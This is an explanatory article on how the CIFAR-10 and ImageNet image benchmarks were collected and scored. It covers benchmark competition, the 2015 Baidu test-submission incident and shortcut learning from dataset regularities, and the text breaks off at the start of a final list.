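# CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: how two image benchmarks reward the exploitation of dataset regularities

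## How CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were made and how they are scored

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two collections of labelled photographs that researchers have used since about 2010 to train and rank image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 very small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. ImageNet is far larger, and the part that most people mean by the name holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each serves as a benchmark, a fixed dataset with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare methods. The score depends only on the labels that the classifier gives. If the ships in a collection are nearly always on water, a program that recognises them by the water will score much the same as one that recognises them by their hulls. How often a collection makes this possible depends on how people gathered and checked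 the pictures.

### Classifiers, test sets and scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its first guess. The classifier learns from labelled images instead of hand-written rules. Training means running it on these images, measuring how far its scores are from the labels, and adjusting its parameters, the many values that determine its scores, to reduce the error. Training can use any pattern that lowers the error, and nothing in the standard procedure indicates which part of the picture the label refers to.

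Most classifiers tested on the two datasets are convolutional networks. These slide small filters across the picture and stack many layers of them, so later layers respond to combinations of what earlier ones detected. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into square patches and combine information from all of them at every layer.

A classifier with enough parameters can simply memorise its training images, so researchers keep some labelled images out of training and use them for scoring. These are the test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the reasoning formally. Suppose that labelled images $(x, y)$ come from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. What one would like to know about a classifier $f$ is its error rate over all of $\mathcal{D}$:

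$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Since nobody can compute that, researchers compute the error rate on a test set $S$ and let it stand in for the other:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$$

The substitution works if the test images are drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and nobody used them to choose $f$. Sampling error is then small, since a 95% confidence interval with 10,000 test images extends at most about one percentage point either way.

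$\mathcal{D}$ stands for whatever mixture of photographing, searching and filtering produced this particular collection, not for "photographs of cats" in general. If that process leaves a pattern in the training images, it leaves the same pattern in the test images, and a classifier that relies on the pattern scores well. A dataset regularity is any pattern in the images that predicts the label within the dataset, whatever its cause. A dataset artefact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, processed or labelled the images, and not from what the objects are.

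Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right, and there are two common ways of counting. Top-1 accuracy gives credit only when the first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy gives credit when the label is anywhere among the first five guesses. CIFAR-10 has so few classes that papers report only the top-1 figure. The organisers of the ImageNet competition preferred top-5, because each photograph carries one label however many things are in it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where a classifier has no way of knowing which fruit to name. In their notation, image $i$ has the label $C_i$, the classifier returns guesses $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if $c_{ij} = C_i$ and 1 otherwise. The error over $N$ images is

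$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j d_{ij}$$

The organisers also tried top-1 error and a "hierarchical" error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. The choice of measure affects the scores more than the ranking. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested had a top-1 accuracy of 83% and a top-5 accuracy of 96%. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, and 0.1% (top-1) or 0.5% (top-5) on ImageNet.

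### CIFAR-10

The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from a bigger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, which Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman assembled at MIT and New York University. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) reports that they used Google, Flickr, Altavista and other search engines to look up every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun. They threw out exact duplicates and mostly white pictures, since the latter tended to be synthetic figures, and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture kept its search term as a rough label, which Krizhevsky calls "extremely unreliable".

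Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton therefore paid students to clean up ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each student took one class and went through every picture found by searching for the class name. These 3,000 candidates were too few, so the student also went through the results for narrower terms, such as cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate for ship. The student only had to remove unsuitable pictures. A picture could stay if the class name was a likely answer to the question "What is in this picture?", if it looked like a photograph, and if it showed a single prominent instance of the object. According to the instruction sheet, wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly excluding one, but students should also include unusual viewpoints and some cluttered backgrounds. They were paid by the hour, so they had no financial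 reason to rush. Krizhevsky's team then checked every label and removed the duplicates they could find by comparing pixel values.

This left 6,000 pictures per class. The team randomly picked 5,000 from each class for training and kept the other 1,000 for testing, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. They set some class boundaries by convention. According to Krizhevsky's web page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither the truck nor the automobile class. Randomly splitting one pool comes about as close as a real dataset can to the textbook assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. But it also puts the pool's quirks in both sets, so it gives no protection against them.

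The parent collection is no longer available from its creators, who apologised and took it offline in the summer of 2020. *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), a statement from the Irish research funder SFI, credits the withdrawal to a study by Abeba Birhane, a PhD candidate in Dublin. The creators had used nouns from WordNet as search terms without removing the slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, others had labels such as "child molester", and some were sexual pictures taken without consent. The creators did not try to repair the collection because, as Gizmodo reported, the images were too numerous and too small for inspection by hand to guarantee the result. They also asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

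CIFAR-10 stayed in circulation, and the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry notes that the larger dataset, Tiny Images, has been retracted. In 2019, Recht and colleagues could still draw new test pictures from Tiny Images, the original source. Doing that today would mean ignoring its creators' request.

### ImageNet

ImageNet also starts from WordNet, whose entries ("synsets", or sets of synonyms) form a hierarchy in which, for instance, whippet sits below dog. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the full collection contained 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014. According to *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), "ImageNet" usually refers to a smaller dataset, the classification data from the 2012 round of the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a competition that ran every year from 2010 to 2017.

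The competition set has 1,000 classes, and no class is a subtype of another. The organisers first drew synsets at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they dropped classes that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach", and in 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Barocas and colleagues count 118 dog breeds in the final list but only three classes of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Every class has the same number of scoring images, so nearly 12% of an ImageNet score comes from pictures of dogs.

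The 2012 data consist of 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class). The training images came directly from the full collection. The organisers gathered additional images by the same procedure and divided them at random into the validation and test sets. They kept the test labels secret, so people scoring models outside the competition used the validation set, and most papers now treat it as the test set. The training and scoring images are a little less closely linked than in CIFAR-10, because they come from repeated use of one procedure rather than from a single shuffled pool.

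### One photograph, from web search to test label

A benchmark image might start as a photograph that a whippet's owner took of the dog in a field and posted on Flickr.

Some regularities come from how people take photographs, before anyone at ImageNet collects or labels them. Krizhevsky noticed that in Tiny Images the colour of a corner pixel correlates with the colour of its mirror image on the other side, and suggested that this happens because people centre the main object and hold the camera straight. Objects in the ImageNet competition's photographs are also large. In the average class the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller benchmark. People also choose the setting, so if most of them photograph whippets on grass, grass becomes evidence for "whippet".

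ImageNet's collectors next queried several search engines with the synonyms in the synset. Each query returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures, so the collectors added variants such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages. One of these queries finds the photograph. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the query fixes the label, so the picture can enter the dataset only as a whippet. The search also selects pictures by what people write about them, so it misses a whippet whose owner typed only the dog's name. Features that are more common in the pictures it finds, perhaps a show pose or a breeder's watermark, become part of how whippets look in ImageNet.

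Raw search results are bad, and somebody has to clean them. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gives an idea of how bad. For that study, researchers collected 1.45 million Flickr pictures for 100 ImageNet classes with no human filtering, and their manual inspections put the share of correct labels between 10% and 50%, depending on the class. (The pictures date from 2014 to 2019, after ImageNet's construction, so the figure is only a rough guide to what the original collectors faced.)

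Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did the cleaning. Barocas and colleagues report that about 49,000 people from 167 countries took part. For example, a worker saw the definition of "whippet", a link to the Wikipedia article and a grid of candidate pictures, and selected every picture that contained a whippet, no matter how cluttered the scene or how much of the dog was hidden. Recht and colleagues used grids of 48 pictures when they rebuilt the task. Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes it needed depended on the class. At least ten people voted on an initial sample from each class, and the organisers used their level of agreement to decide how much consensus to require. "Burmese cat" might need five voters, and "cat" far fewer.

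Accepting images by vote also introduces regularities. Easily recognised pictures pass more often than odd ones, so the strictness of the vote affects how typical, and how easy, the accepted whippet pictures are. The workers also judged one proposed class at a time, without knowing the other 999. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and Tsipras and colleagues argue that non-experts cannot reasonably be expected to tell them apart. If the search for "whippet" had returned a similar slender dog, many workers would have accepted it, and the wrong label would have been treated as correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand, though later studies that let annotators compare classes found more problems.

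Like ImageNet's workers, the students who labelled CIFAR-10 only accepted or rejected the results for a given class. The main difference is that the students had to reject a picture with two equally prominent objects, while ImageNet's workers were told to ignore whatever else was in the picture. ImageNet therefore has many more scenes in which a neighbouring object can indicate the label.

Suppose the accepted photograph goes into the validation set. It is stored with a class number but no record of the field, the caption or the vote. A classifier that has learned from a thousand training images of whippets to label slim dogs on grass as whippets will classify it correctly.

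### AlexNet

In the competition's first two years, the competing systems fed hand-designed image features into fairly simple classifiers. The winners' top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network under the name SuperVision. People now call it AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who had built CIFAR-10 three years earlier. The network had five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). The team trained it on graphics processors, which made a network of that size practical.

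AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%. The runner-up, the ISI team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, though the list of classes had changed somewhat. The margin was 9.8 percentage points. The year before, the best error had fallen by 2.4 points. Accounts that put the margin at nearly 11 points use a second AlexNet entry, which reached 15.3% with extra training images from the full ImageNet collection.

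The 2013 competition drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of them now used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 there were 36 teams, and the best top-5 error was 6.7%.

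## What competition on the two datasets rewards

After AlexNet, a better ImageNet score became the usual argument for adopting a new classifier design. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this convention the "iron rule" of machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a new method is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art, the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark. Hardt adapted the name from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who wrote of an "iron rule of modern science", and combined it with Paul Feyerabend's slogan that in science "anything goes". *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for people, states that any approach is therefore acceptable if it improves the benchmark score.

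The rule does not require designers to explain an improvement. If their new network gains half a percentage point by making better use of the grass behind the whippets, they have satisfied the rule as fully as if it had learned more about the shape of the dog, and they may not know which happened.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the abstracts of papers accepted at major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that the share claiming state-of-the-art performance often exceeded 30%. The effects of this competition on research are harder to establish. Researchers have counted some of them, but the evidence for others consists of anecdotes or reasoning about incentives.

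### Trial and error on CIFAR-10, proof on ImageNet

The two datasets have different roles in the competition, mostly because training on ImageNet takes much more computation. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and ImageNet has nearly 26 times as many training pictures. One pass through its training set therefore processes about 1,250 times as many pixels.

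In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that model builders used CIFAR-10 for architecture search, repeatedly proposing, training and scoring candidate designs, and scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. He calls it folklore that some of the best ImageNet architectures started out on CIFAR-10. Papers With Code, a public index of machine learning papers and results, listed more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 evaluations. That count excludes the unpublished runs behind each paper.

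Training on CIFAR-10 takes so little compute that researchers can tune every setting, and tuning alone changes the score. For example, *Rethinking Vision Architectures with Gated Linear Attention and KAN* (2026) trained a new kind of network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using hardware that included consumer graphics cards, and then trained it further on CIFAR-10 with two recipes. Both recipes started from the same network, but they differed in two settings that guard against memorising the training images and one that turns a normalisation step on or off. Accuracy was 93.01% with one recipe and 93.62% with the other, a difference of 61 test images. Anyone who compares a carefully tuned new design with a carelessly tuned old one could mistake a gap of that size for evidence of a better architecture.

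Researchers have more often used ImageNet to confirm the value of a design that already looked promising. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the field adopted dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling the values that pass between layers) because they improved ImageNet results. Both techniques are now standard far outside image classification.

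The contest may also have determined which family of designs the field pursued. Researchers rushed to convolutional networks after AlexNet won in 2012. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that the win directed attention to AlexNet's particular technology almost by accident. He writes that other architectures, easier to explain and needing much less computation, could have produced the same jump in accuracy, and that if somebody had entered one of them in 2012, it might have attracted the investment instead. Nobody can rerun that history, so his argument remains a conjecture.

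Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a more general disadvantage for new methods. An established method has years of tuned settings, training recipes and software behind it, and a new one has to match all of that to get a respectable score. Their main example is machine translation, where neural approaches existed by 1997 but statistical systems dominated for many more years. The mechanism is plausible, and the tuning example above shows how it could work on a small scale. But ideas that disappeared are hard to count, so the evidence that ideas are lost this way comes from a few that survived.

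Claims about reporting call for similar caution. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, observes that researchers seldom re-implement and compare existing methods because a novel method has a much better chance of publication. *Position* (2026), which discusses the place of ideas in machine learning research, calls the habit of optimising a single score "benchmark myopia". When several changes move the score at once, nobody can tell which one caused the gain, and results that would reveal the mechanism go underreported. Both papers argue from incentives and do not count missing studies. If they are right, the least rewarded work includes the experiments that would show whether a gain came from recognising the object or its background.

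Oh reports that more than half of the pairwise comparisons among the top models on ten public leaderboards failed at least one of three tests. The tests were whether the winner led by more than a negligible margin, won on most tasks, and kept its lead when a few datasets were removed. Those leaderboards average over many tasks or datasets, so the figure does not apply directly to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

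### How far research concentrates on a few datasets

The best measurements of dataset use come from Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They downloaded the Papers With Code index in June 2021 and studied papers from 2015 to 2020. The index sorts papers by task, such as image generation or sentiment analysis. For their main analysis they kept 133 tasks, with 26,691 papers and 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets.

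They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task community uses $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

They multiplied this by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The corrected value is 0 if every dataset gets equal use and 1 if one dataset gets all of it. For example, if one dataset accounts for 70 of every 100 uses and three others for 10 each, the value is 0.60.

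That was also the median across tasks in 2020. In a regression that adjusted for each task's size and age, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The increase in computer vision did not differ significantly from the overall increase, while concentration rose more slowly in language research.

Researchers also often use datasets made for other tasks. Such datasets accounted for 71.9% of dataset use in the median computer vision task, compared with 27.4% in language research. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested on a dataset developed for image generation. ImageNet, which was made for recognising and locating objects, is a regular benchmark for image generation. Most task communities had created more datasets than they imported, but fewer people used the new ones, so a shortage of alternatives does not explain the pattern.

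In a further analysis, Koch and colleagues found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 dataset uses. They had to leave out CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, because the bibliographic database they used for affiliations did not contain Krizhevsky's original report. When the two CIFAR datasets are included, seven institutions account for more than half of the uses.

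The index has gaps and over-represents recent papers, and volunteers assigned many of its task labels. Koch and colleagues checked that concentration still rose under other reasonable choices of method. They find the rise unsurprising, given how much the field values state-of-the-art results, but they did not test what caused it. They also list good reasons for concentration. A community has to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is useful, and large datasets are expensive to make. They say it was beyond the scope of the study to test the suspicion that a few rich institutions steer the research agenda through their datasets.

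### One benchmark as a measure of vision in general

Concentration on a popular benchmark does more harm if people also misread what it measures. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare ImageNet to the museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book, which claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet can no more represent "visual understanding" than the museum can represent the world, since any dataset is finite and reflects the particular purposes and circumstances of the people who made it. They object to treating a score on one benchmark as progress towards a general ability, without denying that benchmarks are useful.

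Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is taken to measure. They object to reasoning like that in AIwire's trade-press report *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), which noted that people have a 5.1% error rate on ImageNet and that the newest systems had gone below 5%, and concluded that the systems were better than people at image recognition.

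Freiesleben and Zezulka lay out what such a conclusion would need. In their notation, $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the inference somebody wants to draw, and $A$ for the extra assumptions that make the inference valid:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

For ImageNet scores to support conclusions about image classification in general, $A$ must include at least three conditions: the scores accurately estimate accuracy on further images of the same kind, they hold up on other relevant datasets, and the classes, pictures and scoring rule represent the task properly. The top-5 rule shows how the third condition can fail. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a classifier gets full credit for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It gets none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street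 sign, even if the dog is sitting in a street and every guess is plausible. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores do not support claims about error rates in general, though they better support claims about which of two models is better.

### Where Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the warning that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes it as a caution against putting competitive pressure on statistical measurement. The law applies to one step of benchmarking, selection by test score, though people often apply it to benchmarks as a whole.

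Benchmark scores become targets when people use them to choose which variant to keep, which paper to accept or which design to build on. Choosing this way favours whatever raises the score, including things nobody wanted. If a laboratory instead trains one network, scores it once on unused pictures and publishes the result whatever it is, the score is free of this distortion.

Competition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet partly rewards luck with the particular test pictures. When researchers repeatedly choose models by their scores on the same test set, those scores can end up higher than the models' accuracy on new pictures from the same source. This is called adaptive overfitting. Experiments with new test sets can measure how much of it happened on the two datasets.

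Competition on the two datasets also rewards skill at using regularities that have little to do with the objects. A network that recognises ships by the water can earn a high score, and a fresh sample from the same collection would confirm it. The score is then an accurate estimate of performance on that collection, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of recognising ships. Ordinary training already picks up such patterns, and selecting designs by score favours those that exploit them best. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how large either effect is.

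### The Baidu case

In 2015 a team broke the rules that the ImageNet organisers had set to limit how much teams could choose models by their test scores. Teams had to send their predictions for the competition's test set to the organisers' server for scoring. According to ImageNet's first notice about the incident, the submission page included the rule "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week".

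According to a statement the organisers posted on the ImageNet website on 2 June 2015, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. Two submissions a week over that period would have come to about 48. The team submitted more than 40 times over five days in March.

The leading teams' error rates were very close at the time. AIwire reports that Microsoft announced a rate of 4.94% on 6 February 2015 and Google one of 4.8% five days later. Baidu announced a rate of 4.58% on 11 May, 0.22 percentage points lower than Google's, a difference of about 220 of the 100,000 test pictures.

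The organisers said extra submissions help a team in two ways. It can pick the best of many nearly identical systems, for a "small but potentially significant advantage", and it can use the test data to decide what to develop next. The gain from picking the best can be roughly estimated. With 100,000 pictures and an error rate near 4.6%, chance shifts a score by about 0.07 points (one standard deviation). If 200 equally good systems made independent errors, the luckiest would score about 0.18 points better than its true error rate. Variants of one system share most of their errors, so Baidu would have gained less than that from luck alone, but using the test results to guide development could have given it more.

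The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Press reports called this a ban. Baidu held an internal inquiry, found that the team's leader, Ren Wu, had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. Wu denied cheating. He read the limit as applying to each person, so that five authors could submit about 260 times over the project, but he conceded that the team had made a mistake by twice exceeding ten submissions in a week.

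The organisers could impose a limit only because they held the labels. The labels for CIFAR-10's test set and ImageNet's validation set come with the downloads, so anyone can test as many variants on them as their hardware allows. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026), for instance, states that its tables give the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates (the learning rate sets how large each adjustment is during training). Selecting results by test accuracy is ordinary practice on public test sets, and is a milder form of what got Baidu's team into trouble on the server.

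Shortcuts raise benchmark scores even when researchers don't reuse the test set. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark's test set but fails where the intended rule would still work. Suppose a researcher compares two designs on pictures held back from the training set and looks at the test set only once. If one design makes better use of backgrounds, it will score higher on both the held-back pictures and the test pictures, because backgrounds help predict the labels in both. The researcher will have followed every rule and still publish the design that relies more on backgrounds, and a limit on submissions would not prevent this.

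### The case for shared tasks

Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems opens with a long list of complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research, invite gaming and lead researchers to build models that exploit data artefacts. He accepts them all ("All of this is true") but argues that competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who thinks the progress is real must grant that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

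Donoho had already made the historical argument in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), which follows the linguist Mark Liberman's account of how the method arose. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and judged it prone to "glamor and deceit" because researchers admired impressive theories and paid too little attention to whether the translations were any good. Funding collapsed and recovered only in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted what Liberman calls the common task framework. In this framework, competitors work on the same task with a public training set, and a referee automatically scores their entries on data they cannot see. A funder could then tell whether a method worked without trusting the people who proposed it.

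Liberman concludes from experience that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they level off. Donoho calls the framework, combined with a culture of prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning, and says the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically.

His later essay also explains why the method is so fast. When data, code and a scoring rule are all public, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and see whether the score improves. Good ideas spread quickly because nobody has to argue about how to compare them. Koch and colleagues worry about concentration but list further advantages. Well-funded institutions pay to collect and label the data, so others can take part more cheaply, and the field depends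 less on slow peer review to recognise progress.

This is a strong case, and most critics accept much of it. Lotfi and colleagues say outright that benchmarking was not a mistake. But competitions may thrive on problems where steady progress is possible anyway, which could also explain Donoho's observation about successful fields. Lotfi and colleagues quote Benjamin Recht, who led the work on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. He likens machine learning practice to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm" that settles on goals where steady progress is possible and ignores the others. CIFAR-10 also doesn't fully fit Donoho's framework, which includes a referee with hidden test data. ImageNet's competition had such a referee, but CIFAR-10 never did. Hardt himself remarks that researchers put test sets online when, under statistical theory, they should have locked them in a vault.

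In the scientific part of his defence, Hardt argues that the ranking of models largely carries over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures do not, and that this ranking is a benchmark's main scientific product. If he is right, a competition can be useful even with a good deal of shortcut use. Two designs that exploit backgrounds equally can still compete fairly on everything else, but the ranking misleads when one is ahead because it exploits them more.

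### What the datasets are used for now

CIFAR-10 has little room left for competition. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reproduces the results of the original Vision Transformer paper, in which the best model reached 99.50% accuracy after pretraining on a much larger dataset. That is about 50 errors per 10,000 images. The fine-tuned transformers in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* reach up to 99.09%.

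Researchers still use the dataset to show that an idea works at all. *Motivation is Something You Need* (2026) trains transformers on it from scratch to demonstrate a new training method and says that state-of-the-art accuracy is not the aim. *Tucker Attention* (2026) uses both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test a less resource-intensive form of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different patches.

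ImageNet has kept more of its old role. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes it as the primary benchmark for advances in computer vision since AlexNet, and values it because results from different institutions are comparable. An unofficial leaderboard, CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, had three models above 90% top-1 accuracy in May 2026:

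| Model | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| CoCa | 91.00% |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% |
| EVA-02-L | 90.06% |

Scores this high usually depend on outside data. CodeSOTA's *The Benchmark that Changed Everything* notes that most top models trained first on the larger ImageNet collection or on huge sets of captioned pictures. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network trained only on the 1,000-class set, scores 84.06%. A ranking that includes both kinds of model compares training data as well as designs, which weakens the common task argument for taking the ranking seriously. *Position* (2025) points out that rankings stay stable across datasets only when all the models trained on the same data.

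Many researchers now use ImageNet without competing on it. *MAPS* (2026) studies how vision models respond to controlled changes in computer-generated scenes, testing 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, uses the dataset to test chatbot-style models that accept images. These models answer in words and sometimes name something outside the list of classes they were given. Earlier tests that supplied the full list marked such answers wrong, but Kisel's test converts each one to the class closest in meaning before scoring it.

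## What it means to exploit a dataset regularity

Critics who say a classifier exploits CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually mean that it gives the right labels for the wrong reasons. The score is not enough to tell whether this is true, and people disagree about which reasons are wrong.

### Overfitting, shortcuts and spurious correlations

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify decision rules by the tests they pass. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. It learned to use location, and did well on new pictures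 with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

| Kind of rule | Training images | New images from the same source | Systematically different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Works | Works | Works |

An ordinary test set reveals overfitting because quirks of particular training images don't recur in new ones, but it can't reveal that a model relies on the location rule, because location predicts the label just as well in the test images.

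*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines shortcuts in terms of features instead of tests. A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that people don't consider relevant to the task. A shortcut is a model's use of such a correlation.

Their main example is the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds by looking at the bird. They write $P_{gt}$ for the distribution of birds and scenes in the world, and $P$ for the distorted version that a dataset samples. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the link between water and "waterbird" is a dataset regularity that also exists in $P_{gt}$, and they call it world-induced. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that regularity exists only in $P$. They call it sampling-induced, and unlike the link with water, it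 is an artefact.

The two definitions differ on a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water and is never shown one on land. Steinmann and colleagues would call its rule a shortcut because it relies on an irrelevant feature. For Geirhos and colleagues, the rule must also fail a fair test, such as a picture of a duck on a lawn. Their definition suits benchmarks better because it leads directly to an experiment. But somebody still has to decide which tests are fair, just as somebody has to decide which features are relevant. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would not.

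The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) instead defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious cue can match the label perfectly, as location did in the stars-and-moons example.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that only 12 of 287 machine learning papers used the term this way. 126 papers used it for correlations that fail to generalise, 104 for those irrelevant to the task, 80 for those that do harm, and 53 for those a person would not use, with some papers counted more than once. A non-causal correlation can still be useful. For example, the brightness of the night helps to predict tides because the moon's phase affects both. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory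 Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and tries to combine the behavioural and causal definitions.

### When the background is the better cue

A small calculation shows how a shortcut can win a fair competition. Suppose a benchmark has two equally common classes, ships and trucks. The vehicle's shape points to the right class in 90% of pictures and the background in 95%, and within each class the two cues go wrong independently. They conflict in 14% of pictures:

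$$P(\text{background right, shape wrong}) = 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$$

$$P(\text{shape right, background wrong}) = 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$$

When background and shape conflict, the background predicts the correct label about twice as often. The best possible rule therefore always follows the background and scores 95%, while a rule that follows shape scores 90%. If somebody photographs the same vehicles against random backgrounds, the background rule drops to 50%, but the shape rule still scores 90%.

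The training procedure worked correctly, because the background rule is the most accurate one for these data. Training on more pictures of the same kind would only reinforce it.

Real networks can combine cues, so randomizing the background and removing it can give very different results for the same network. An ideal classifier adds up the evidence in log-odds, here $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ for the background and $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.2$ for shape. Because the background evidence is stronger, the classifier's guess always follows it, and random backgrounds reduce its accuracy to 50%. If an experimenter instead blanks out the background so that it provides no evidence, the same classifier uses shape alone and scores 90%.

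The other complication is that objects usually offer more than one cue. Add a second object cue that is independently right 90% of the time. When the two object cues agree, they now outweigh the background, and when they disagree, the background decides. Accuracy is

$$0.81 + 0.18 \times 0.95 \approx 98.1\%$$

With random backgrounds, the classifier's accuracy falls eight points to $0.81 + 0.18 \times 0.5 = 90\%$, the same as the best rule based on the object alone. The classifier uses the background, but it still recognises the object as well as a classifier that never used the background.

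### The argument against reading scores at face value

The case for distrusting high scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can be put in five steps:

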